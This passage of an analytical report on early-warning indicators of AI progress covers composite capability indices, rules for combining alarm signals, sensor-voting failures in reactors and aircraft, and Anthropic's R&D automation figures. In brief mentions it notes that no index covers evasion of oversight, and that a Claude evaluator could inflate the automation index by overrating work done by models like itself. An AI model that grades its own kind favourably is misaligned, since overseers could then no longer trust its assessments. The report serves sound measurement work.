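Four of Moore and Shiskin's six criteria apply to AI indicators with little change. Observers can ask whether a measure has a plausible causal link to the target event, comes from sound data, moves smoothly and is published promptly. The other two, conformity and consistent timing, can only be judged against past target events. A rule's hit rate is uncertain even with six recessions to test it on, and it is unknown for events that have never happened, such as the automation of AI research.

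AI also lacks agreed dates for the events an index would try to predict. For recessions, a committee of economists at the NBER decides the start and end dates, using judgement instead of a formula. The Conference Board, which publishes the leading index, has no part in the decision, so it can't adjust the standard its index is judged against. An AI index would need a similar body, separate from both the developers and the index's publisher. Without one, people will argue about whether the event has happened, as they already do over Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

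The weighting formula would go wrong in a particular way. Economists can estimate volatility over decades, since hours and share prices have been on the list since 1938. AI benchmarks can saturate within a few years, and their scores then stop moving. Suppose two benchmarks each have a σ of 4 points a month and so a weight of 50%. If one saturates and its σ drops to 0.5, its weight rises to 89%. The index would then consist mostly of the benchmark that no longer measures anything. (How existing indices of AI capability handle such problems is a separate matter.)

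Weighting by co-movement is risky too. Financial markets falling together is part of the danger, but AI scores can rise together because of leaked questions or a change of harness as well as a broad advance, and the formula would amplify the rise in each case. A duplicate indicator would also raise the index, since it correlates perfectly with its original. A jump in one dangerous skill would barely move the index, like the single stressed market in the table.

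Real-time archiving is the practice most worth copying. McGuckin and his colleagues could test the index fairly only because government archives had kept the unrevised figures. Anyone who builds an AI index should save each month's scores as first published, along with the list of components, the weights, the harness versions and the alarm rule. Otherwise a later evaluation will use corrected scores and only the benchmarks that are still in use, which will make the index look better than it was.

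Observers could also get some cases to score by checking which indicators moved before smaller past events, such as the arrival of reasoning models. But an indicator that moved before AI improved at mathematics might not move before AI automates research, just as the series that had predicted earlier recessions mostly failed to predict the one in 1990.

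## Composite indices of AI capability: how they are built and what they hide

The closest AI equivalent of the economic indices is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from scores on dozens of benchmarks. The economic index is meant to predict a recession, but ECI only estimates how capable each AI model is, so anyone who wants warning of a particular event still has to decide what a rise in ECI implies.

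### How the Epoch index places a model

ECI uses *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the theory makes it possible to compare students who took different exams of different difficulty. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies it to AI by treating an AI system as the student and a task as the exam question. The formula given earlier for benchmark difficulty, in which success depends only on ability minus difficulty, is its simplest version. ECI adds a slope:

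expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

*C* is the model's capability, or ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, which tests machine learning programming, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

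| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI therefore behaves like the concentrated test in the earlier example, and WeirdML like the spread one.

To place a new model, Epoch AI in effect runs the formula backwards:

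C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α.

Suppose a model scores 45% on WeirdML and 70% on ARC-AGI.

- WeirdML: 145.4 + ln(0.45/0.55)/0.08 = 142.9
- ARC-AGI: 145.4 + ln(0.70/0.30)/0.21 = 149.4

No single capability value would produce both scores, so the fitted value is a compromise. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the best fit is roughly the value at which the two errors, each multiplied by its benchmark's slope, cancel out, which here is 148.5. A model at 148.5 should score 56% on WeirdML, 11 points higher than the observed score, and 66% on ARC-AGI, 4 points lower than observed. The fit is much closer to 149.4, the estimate from ARC-AGI alone, than to 142.9, the estimate from WeirdML alone, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope and so locates a model more precisely.

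Epoch AI adjusts scores to a common range and includes a model in its published index only if at least four of the model's adjusted scores fall between 10% and 90%.

### How benchmarks connect models from different years

The example took each benchmark's difficulty and slope as known, but Epoch AI estimates them together with the models' capabilities, from the scores alone. This works because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark. Epoch AI's published scores show this overlap on three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath.

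| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI in that edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 11% | none listed | none listed | 96.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | none listed | 125.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking) | February 2025 | none listed | 58% | 3% | 139.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | August 2025 | none listed | 87% | 25% | 150.0 |

LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, so they have to be linked through other models. GPT-4 took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, which allows the difficulty of those two benchmarks to be compared, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet links OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath in the same way. The GPT-4 link is weak because its scores, 92% and 1%, are near the ends of the curve, where models of quite different capability score almost the same. Other models and benchmarks have to make up for that. The edition behind the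 table had 147 models and 39 benchmarks but only 1,123 scores, about a fifth of the possible number.

The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score, nor would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI sets the scale by choosing values of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, so only differences between models are informative.

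The fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval, except for the two anchor models, whose values are fixed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's table of leading models gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and developers have released stronger models since.

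Because Epoch AI fits everything jointly, new data can change an old model's score. Grok 4 had an ECI of 145.9 in the edition with the mathematics tests and 147.4 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. This 1.5-point change is well within the margin of error, but it could determine whether an alarm set at a fixed level goes off.

### A weighted average of selected tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a small set of evaluations, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses and runs itself. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, dated November 2026.

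| Category | Test | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line environment | 10% |
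| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks in the same kind of environment | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Difficult physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual accuracy and avoidance of invented answers | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard questions on knowledge and reasoning | 10% |

Anyone can see the weights in this index and recompute it with different ones. In ECI, a benchmark's influence depends on its estimated slope and noise rather than on a weight someone chose.

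The main disadvantage of a weighted average is that its meaning changes when its tests are replaced. Artificial Analysis replaces tests once they saturate. Version 4.0 of its index, in January 2026, swapped three older tests for harder ones, and the top score fell from 73 to 50 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*). In June, version 4.1 dropped an instruction-following test because it no longer separated the best models, and Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). An August update replaced some of the AI graders and moved one test to a newer release, and Claude Opus 5 led with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), up from 61 in July. When version 5.0 came out in October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

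Over that period, the top score went from 73 to 50, 60, 63 and then 58. Neither fall reflects a weaker model, but someone who plotted the scores might conclude that AI had become less capable twice in a year.

New weights can also change the ranking. Version 4.0 gave four categories 25% each. Version 4.1 gave agents 34%, coding 24%, science 24% and general ability 18%. If only the weights had changed, two invented models would have swapped places:

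| | Agents | Coding | Science | General | Index, 4.0 weights | Index, 4.1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 55.0 | 52.6 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 53.4 |

Version 5.0 changed a comparison that matters for policy by more, the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The gap grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5.0, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Because private questions or hidden answers now account for 60% of the weight, the site concludes that some open models had owed part of their scores to public questions. That may be right, but version 5.0 also gave more weight to practical agent tasks, and open models may be worse at those. Running the open models on the old and new tests separately would show how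 much each change contributed.

Scores are comparable only within the same version of the index, so Artificial Analysis has to rerun old models after each change, which takes time. In early November, Raschka (2026) found 87 of the 110 models in his gallery of model designs on the Artificial Analysis site, but only 15 had a version 5.0 total. Since October, Artificial Analysis has also published a Progress Index, which follows ECI's approach and places the main language models since November 2022 on one scale. It is the better of the company's two indices for detecting a change in pace.

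### What one number is good for

Epoch AI notes that a benchmark typically saturates within one to three years. Because ECI links benchmarks, it can track capabilities over longer periods than any single test. For example, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Combining tests also reduces noise. If a model's score estimated from one benchmark has a typical error of 6 ECI points, using nine benchmarks with independent errors would reduce it to about 2. The real gain is smaller because benchmarks share sources of error, such as weak elicitation.

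The strongest argument for a composite index is that benchmark scores tend to rise together. In Epoch AI's data, one common factor explains about half the variance, so a single number captures much of what the benchmarks measure.

A composite index is less reliable for ranking the leading models, as the instability at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard showed. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5 at 61, Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI's index, the ECI, reversed that order, with GPT-5.6 Sol first, Fable 5 at 161 and Opus 5 at 159. Fable 5's ECI score has an interval of about three points on either side, so both indices are best read as showing the three models roughly level.

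### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay he wrote for the research organisation Forethought. He accepts that a model with a higher score is probably better, but he objects to claims about how much better it is, and so to claims that progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down.

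The size of a step on the ECI scale depends on the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, raising the score from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability, and raising it from 88% to 98% is 1.9 units. If the curve were a straight line, the second step would be less than half as large as the first.

The data don't show which curve is right. Lewis points out that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and that the two fitted almost equally well, each explaining about 86% or 87% of the variation in scores.

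Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because another reasonable curve would leave the broad picture much the same. A model's ECI and its simple rank among models correlate at about 0.97. The objection has more force for particular gaps. The paper's model put the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at perhaps double that between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had the opposite impression. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that jump feel smaller, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable because those models have few scores. Lewis thinks the scale can't support the comparison.

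METR's time horizon has a natural unit, hours, but the same advance can still look very different depending on whether it is measured in hours or in doublings. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Measured in doublings, it was about 1.3, or roughly 6.5 ECI points at Epoch AI's launch-era conversion, which looks like an ordinary good update.

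The same difficulty affects estimates of speed, such as the finding that Anthropic's benchmark index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. A ratio of two speeds depends on the assumption that the steps are equal throughout the scale. Comparing the dates of events, such as when a model first completed a certain kind of project, doesn't need that assumption.

### Tests that change along with the models

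Lewis's more serious criticism concerns the benchmarks themselves. Designers build tests that distinguish between current models and the ones they expect soon, and evaluators drop tests that don't. If designers add many difficult coding tests just as developers concentrate on coding, models' scores on the index will rise faster partly because the index now measures more of what they are good at.

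This might explain the well-known speed-up in progress in 2024, which appears in both ECI and METR's time horizons. The two measures may not be independent confirmation of it, because 2024 was also when designers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and when developers introduced reasoning models, which are especially good at such tests. In Lewis's analysis of Epoch AI's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The same improvement in a model produces a larger rise in score on a steeper benchmark.

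The fit estimates a slope for each benchmark, which is supposed to correct for some being steeper than others. This correction relies on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once shifted and stretched. If that is false, some of the change in the tests can be counted as change in the models' capabilities.

Lewis sees a similar join in METR's measure, between two sets of tasks. The task suite he examined combined short software tasks, roughly the easiest quarter, with longer ones. Models began to improve faster at about the point where they finished the short tasks and started on the long ones. Long tasks show larger differences between models because many steps must go right, as with the ten sums in a row described earlier. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%.

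If this explanation is right, ECI and the time horizon share a source of error, so their agreement adds little evidence. But the evidence for the explanation is weak, as Lewis acknowledges. Newer benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case the fit handles them correctly. Older benchmarks may also look shallow only because most models in the data are recent and score near the ceiling on them. Lewis had to look up some benchmark release dates himself, and his comparison before and after 2024 is rough.

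Epoch AI also found the speed-up in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in its own analysis of time horizons, but not on WeirdML. Lewis replies that this pattern fits his account, since most of the mathematics tests are new and steep while WeirdML is shallow. The pattern is suggestive, but WeirdML is a single benchmark and could miss a real change in other skills.

A better test would score models from 2023 to 2026 on several benchmarks that, like WeirdML, cover a wide range of capability without saturating. If the speed-up appeared there too, a change in benchmarks could not explain it. Until someone does this, the agreement between ECI and METR on the 2024 speed-up deserves less weight than agreement between two independent measurements.

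Lewis concludes that economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress, because revenue and employment matter in themselves. But he notes that they lag, so they may be of little use for early warning. His recommendation to replace general questions about capability with specific ones is more useful for a portfolio. For cyberattacks, for example, an observer could look at incidents, insurance premiums and dedicated tests.

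### Weights that nobody chose

ECI weights its benchmarks, although Epoch AI doesn't set the weights by hand. The index uses each benchmark's overall score rather than the answers to individual questions, because many benchmarks publish only the overall score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight. In the placement example, splitting WeirdML in two would lower the model's ECI from 148.5 to about 147.8, even though its answers would be the same.

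A subject with many similar benchmarks gains influence over a composite index, as happened on the Open LLM Leaderboard. For its index, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, which should reduce this effect, but a skill that few people test still can't have much weight. The index also leaves out tests that rank models by pairwise comparison, because its formula needs a score between 0 and 1.

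Developers also influence the data, since some scores come from their own reports and they may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own evaluations and by using independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. It is less able to correct for developers training their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so its index may understate the gap between open and closed models. The wider gap in version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index is consistent with that.

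ECI, like a plain average, can hide a jump in one dangerous skill. Suppose an index built with ECI's formula combines 40 equally difficult and equally noisy benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.15. A model scores 50% on 39 of them and 20% on the last, a cyberattack test. Its successor scores 80% on that test and still 50% on the others. The successor's index is only 0.4 points higher. Fable 5's interval extends about eight times that far on either side, so nobody would notice the change.

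Epoch AI's published data contain a harmless example of the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model specialised for programming, solved 84% of GSM8K, while the much larger Falcon-180B solved 54%. Their ECI scores were nearly equal, at 113.6 and 114.0. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low even if they are very capable in their field.

The Artificial Analysis index has the same limitation. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 in total on version 5.0, but the category scores Raschka calculated for it range from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work. A model that scored 26 in every category would get the same total.

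To remedy this, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills, all on the general scale. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The cyber index is the most useful for warning because it includes many cyber benchmarks that are not in the general index. None of the three domain indices covers biology or evasion of oversight. Each requires at least two benchmarks in its domain, so a skill with only one good test can't have an index.

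### Four scores instead of one

An index with a few dimensions is a compromise between a single number and a long list of scores. In August 2026, one group of researchers rebuilt ECI with four abilities for each model, partly so that people and models could be placed on the same scale. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single capability scale can't represent this pattern, because whoever ranks higher on it should score higher on every benchmark.

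Their formula gives each benchmark four weights, one for each ability:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).

The θ values are the model's abilities, the *a* values are the benchmark's weights, *d* is its difficulty, and *g* is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options. A strong ability can make up for a weak one because the formula adds them. The researchers also included nine levels of human performance, from the average person to committees of experts, as if they were models that had taken the tests.

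They named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human level |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with a skilled generalist |
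| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unclear, because nobody had run the tests on the best models |

The researchers caution that the science result reflects the breadth of models' recall more than an ability to do science. Extending recent trends, they estimate that models will pass committees of experts on the agentic axis by mid-2027. On the fluid axis, they estimate that models will match a domain expert by spring 2027 and overtake the top human performers by mid-2028.

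The four-axis version predicted hidden scores much better than a single index did, which is good evidence that a single index loses real information. The dates are much less certain. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark had scores, so several quite different solutions explained the data about equally well, and repeated runs of the program produced different axes. All the runs agreed on the axes after the program was given a rule that an expert is at least as good as a generalist on every axis, and a mild expectation that each release in a model family improves on the one before.

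The ten runs still differed in where they placed the human levels. Six produced the results in the table. In the other four, the human levels were lower on the agentic axis and higher on the fluid one, so the models were about to pass every human level on agentic tasks but had not yet reached the average person on fluid intelligence. Both groups of runs fitted the scores equally well, so someone who saw only one group could be wrong by months or years about when AI would reach expert level.

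The assumption that each release improves on the last is a particular problem for early warning. It partly determines a new model's position when the model has few scores, so the index is least informative just after release, when a warning would be most valuable. Running more of the same benchmarks on new models and on people would reduce the need for this assumption. The researchers suggest starting with the older question-answering tests, which are probably inexpensive to run and would fill a large gap in the table.

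## Averaging, voting or watching for disagreement

An observer can turn several readings into an alarm by averaging them, counting how many indicators have passed their alarm levels, or measuring how far the indicators have moved apart. Every composite index uses some form of averaging. The three rules can produce different results on the same day.

Suppose four indicators report every quarter, and the observer converts each reading to standard units, where 0 means the indicator rose at its usual speed and +1 means it rose one standard deviation faster. The averaging rule raises an alarm when the average reaches 1.5, the voting rule when at least two indicators read +2 or more, and the disagreement rule when the standard deviation of the four readings is at least 1.5.

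| Readings | Average | Indicators at +2 or more | Standard deviation | Rules that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| +3, +3, −1, −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | voting, disagreement |
| +4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | disagreement |
| +2.5, +2.5, +2.5, +2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 | averaging, voting |
| +1, +1, −3, −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | disagreement |

The right rule for combining indicators depends on how the target event affects them. Suppose each reading contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the event raises all four indicators by 1, the readings (+1, +1, +1, +1) and (+3, +3, −1, −1) both give a likelihood ratio of 7.4. Only the total matters, so averaging loses no relevant information. If the event instead raises two of the four by 3, and nobody knows in advance which two, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 for the even readings and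 about 1,350 for the uneven ones. Averaging misses this difference because both sets of readings have an average of 1.

The last row shows a weakness of the disagreement rule. It ignores direction, so it raises the same alarm when two indicators fall sharply as when two rise sharply.

### Voting

The standard indicator from the first section has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. With three independent copies of that quality, the chance that at least two fire when the event is coming is

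3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896,

and the other rates follow in the same way. The last two columns below assume that half the time all three indicators simply repeat one reading, and that they are independent the rest of the time.

| Alarm rule | Hit rate, independent | False alarm rate, independent | Hit rate, half repeated | False alarm rate, half repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2% | 27.1% | 89.6% | 18.6% |
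| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 84.8% | 6.4% |
| Three of three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 5.1% |

When indicators are dependent, every rule performs more like a single indicator. The one-of-three rule loses much of its protection against misses. The unanimous rule catches more events, but its false alarm rate rises about fiftyfold. With a prior of 10%, a unanimous alarm at this level of dependence implies a 59% chance of the event, compared with 98% if the indicators were independent.

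A simple vote also treats good and bad indicators alike. Suppose two weak indicators fire, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a standard indicator does not fire, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.22. A two-of-three rule raises the alarm, even though the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.22 ≈ 0.5, which halves the odds of the event. Weighting each vote by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio fixes this, but only if the ratios are known.

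Nuclear reactor protection systems have used voting for decades. They typically measure a quantity such as coolant pressure on three or four separate channels and shut the reactor down when two of the readings pass the limit. A single faulty channel therefore can't cause a false shutdown or block a real one. With four channels, engineers can also take one out for testing and still have a two-of-three vote.

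Reactor shutdown systems have a very good record, but their remaining failures mostly have a shared cause. A study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995 put the chance that a shutdown would fail without operator action at a few in 100,000 demands, and attributed most of it to common-cause failures. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the channels gave the right signal, but both breakers that should have cut power to the control rods stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. Investigators then discovered that the breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier and nobody had noticed. Both times, the voting had worked and the breakers had failed to act on the result.

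### Two sensors that disagree

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its original flight software could push the nose down based on just one of them. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, one sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the other, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157.

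Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have a cockpit alert for disagreement between the sensors. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety and planned to fix it in a later update. Nobody can know whether the alert would have saved either flight, since pilots would still have had to work out what the software was doing. But the sensors disagreed from the start of the Lion Air flight, and neither the crew nor the software acted on the disagreement.

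Averaging the two sensors would not have been much better, since the result would have been about 10 degrees wrong. A vote needs at least three sensors, because comparing two can show that one is wrong but not which one. The redesigned software compares the two readings and stops pushing the nose down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

Voting among three sensors can also give the wrong answer if two of them fail in the same way. An Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, in November 2008 after water froze inside two of its three angle sensors and blocked them at nearly the same value. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, because it disagreed with the other two.

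### How strange a combination is

Aircraft sensors measure the same quantity, so any large difference is suspicious. AI indicators measure different things and normally differ, so an observer needs to know whether they differ more than usual. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures this. If **x** is the list of current readings, **μ** the list of their usual values and Σ the matrix of their usual variances and covariances, the squared distance is

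d² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**).

For two indicators in standard units with correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the correlation is 0.8. The squared distance is (1 + 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 10 for readings of +1 and −1, and (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 4.4 for readings of +2 and +2. If the readings are normally distributed, a squared distance of 10 or more occurs about once in 150 periods, and 4.4 or more about once in nine. The mixed pair is rarer because two indicators that usually rise together have moved in opposite directions, even though each reading is ordinary on its own. If the indicators were uncorrelated, the squared distance would be 2 for the mixed pair and 8 for the matching pair.

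The formula also splits into a part for joint movement and a part for disagreement:

d² = (x + y)² / (2(1 + ρ)) + (x − y)² / (2(1 − ρ)).

The whole distance comes from disagreement when the readings are +1 and −1, and from joint movement when they are +2 and +2. Readings of +4 and +4 have a squared distance of 17.8 without any disagreement, so an observer who wants a disagreement alarm should watch only the disagreement part.

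Both parts depend heavily on the correlation. If it is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the squared distance for +1 and −1 drops from 10 to 5, and a reading at least that unusual occurs about once in 12 periods. Correlations between benchmarks are often estimated from a handful of models, too few to tell 0.6 from 0.8. The matrix Σ also has no inverse unless there are more past periods than indicators. Someone with 40 benchmarks and two years of monthly data would have to group the benchmarks first.

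Finance provides the longest test of this measure. Mark Kritzman and Yuanzhen Li proposed a "turbulence" index in *Skulls, Financial Turbulence, and Risk Management* (2010). The title refers to the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who developed the distance while comparing measurements of human skulls. Kritzman and Li applied it to the returns of several kinds of investment, so that a day counts as turbulent if returns are unusually large or if markets that normally move together come apart. (The European Central Bank's stress index does something different, giving more weight to stress that moves together.)

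The peaks of the index matched known crises. Turbulence tended to last for weeks once it began, and during it risky investments earned poor returns for their risk. Kritzman and Li reported that reducing risk at those times would have improved several investment strategies. They tested this on past data and didn't claim to predict when turbulence would start. An equivalent index for AI would probably be better at showing that the usual relations between indicators have broken down than at predicting when they will.

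### Claude's share of research and the pace of progress

Anthropic published two figures in August and September 2026 that seemed to conflict. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, the level that counts as a dramatic acceleration under its safety policy. In September it said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

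The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, whose scale Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

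The two figures may not conflict. If Claude did the 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% on which Claude collaborates also went one and a half times as fast, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. This is a toy calculation, since it counts only labour and ignores the time that experiments take to run, but it gives some idea of how large a gap between the two readings should cause concern.

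If a real gap remains, there are three candidate explanations.

*Uneven progress* would mean that Claude has taken over the easier parts of research while the difficult parts limit its overall speed. METR's assessment fits this, since staff told its researchers that progress comes mainly from people working with AI, not from AI alone.

Either figure could also be *a broken indicator*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how the work on each was done, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation level. An evaluator that overrates work done by models like itself would inflate the index, and a newer version might inflate it by a different amount.

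The other figure had a simpler problem, which was its wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the risk report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate, but it made a figure very close to the threshold look like a clear negative. Any vote has this weakness, because it counts 1.97 as no alarm and 2.01 as an alarm.

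*A lag* would mean that the research is already faster but the results haven't reached the models that people measure. Only under this explanation should measured progress catch up. It did rise quickly. thezvi lists published estimates of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card, 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card and 1.9 in METR's assessment, all within about six weeks. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included unreleased models. Those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

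On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what Anthropic has observed in current models. The policy allows this, since the company may "observe or expect" a doubling. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. The filing also says that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, and that Anthropic has in the past identified an acceleration only after it happened.

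A lag is therefore the best-supported explanation, but it doesn't account for everything. Progress sped up from October 2025, when Claude led almost none of the work, so Claude's leading role can't have caused the early part of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, and that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the data.

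Further data could distinguish a lag from uneven progress. If Claude's share climbs to 50% while progress stays at about twice its old rate, the remaining human work is probably limiting it. If progress accelerates again a few months after each rise in Claude's share, a lag becomes more likely.

The estimates of pace also disagree with each other. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Different sets of tasks can also produce such gaps. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Anthropic's capability index with Epoch AI's and guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while high-level mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. Todd considers agentic coding more important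 for a feedback loop, and so would give Anthropic's index more attention.

### Much more code, a few more releases

The gap is wider in software, and the data are better. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did afterwards. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from code autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

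| Measure | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30% |

Lines of code rose to about 17 times their earlier level, while releases increased moderately. Someone using code volume to measure AI's effect on software would have expected a far larger change than someone using releases.

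Demirer and colleagues favour uneven progress as the explanation. People still review the code and decide what to publish, so their time limits the result. The estimates fit an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and anything below 1 means that the two mostly need each other. In a simplified version of their model, with one step and equal weights,

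output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

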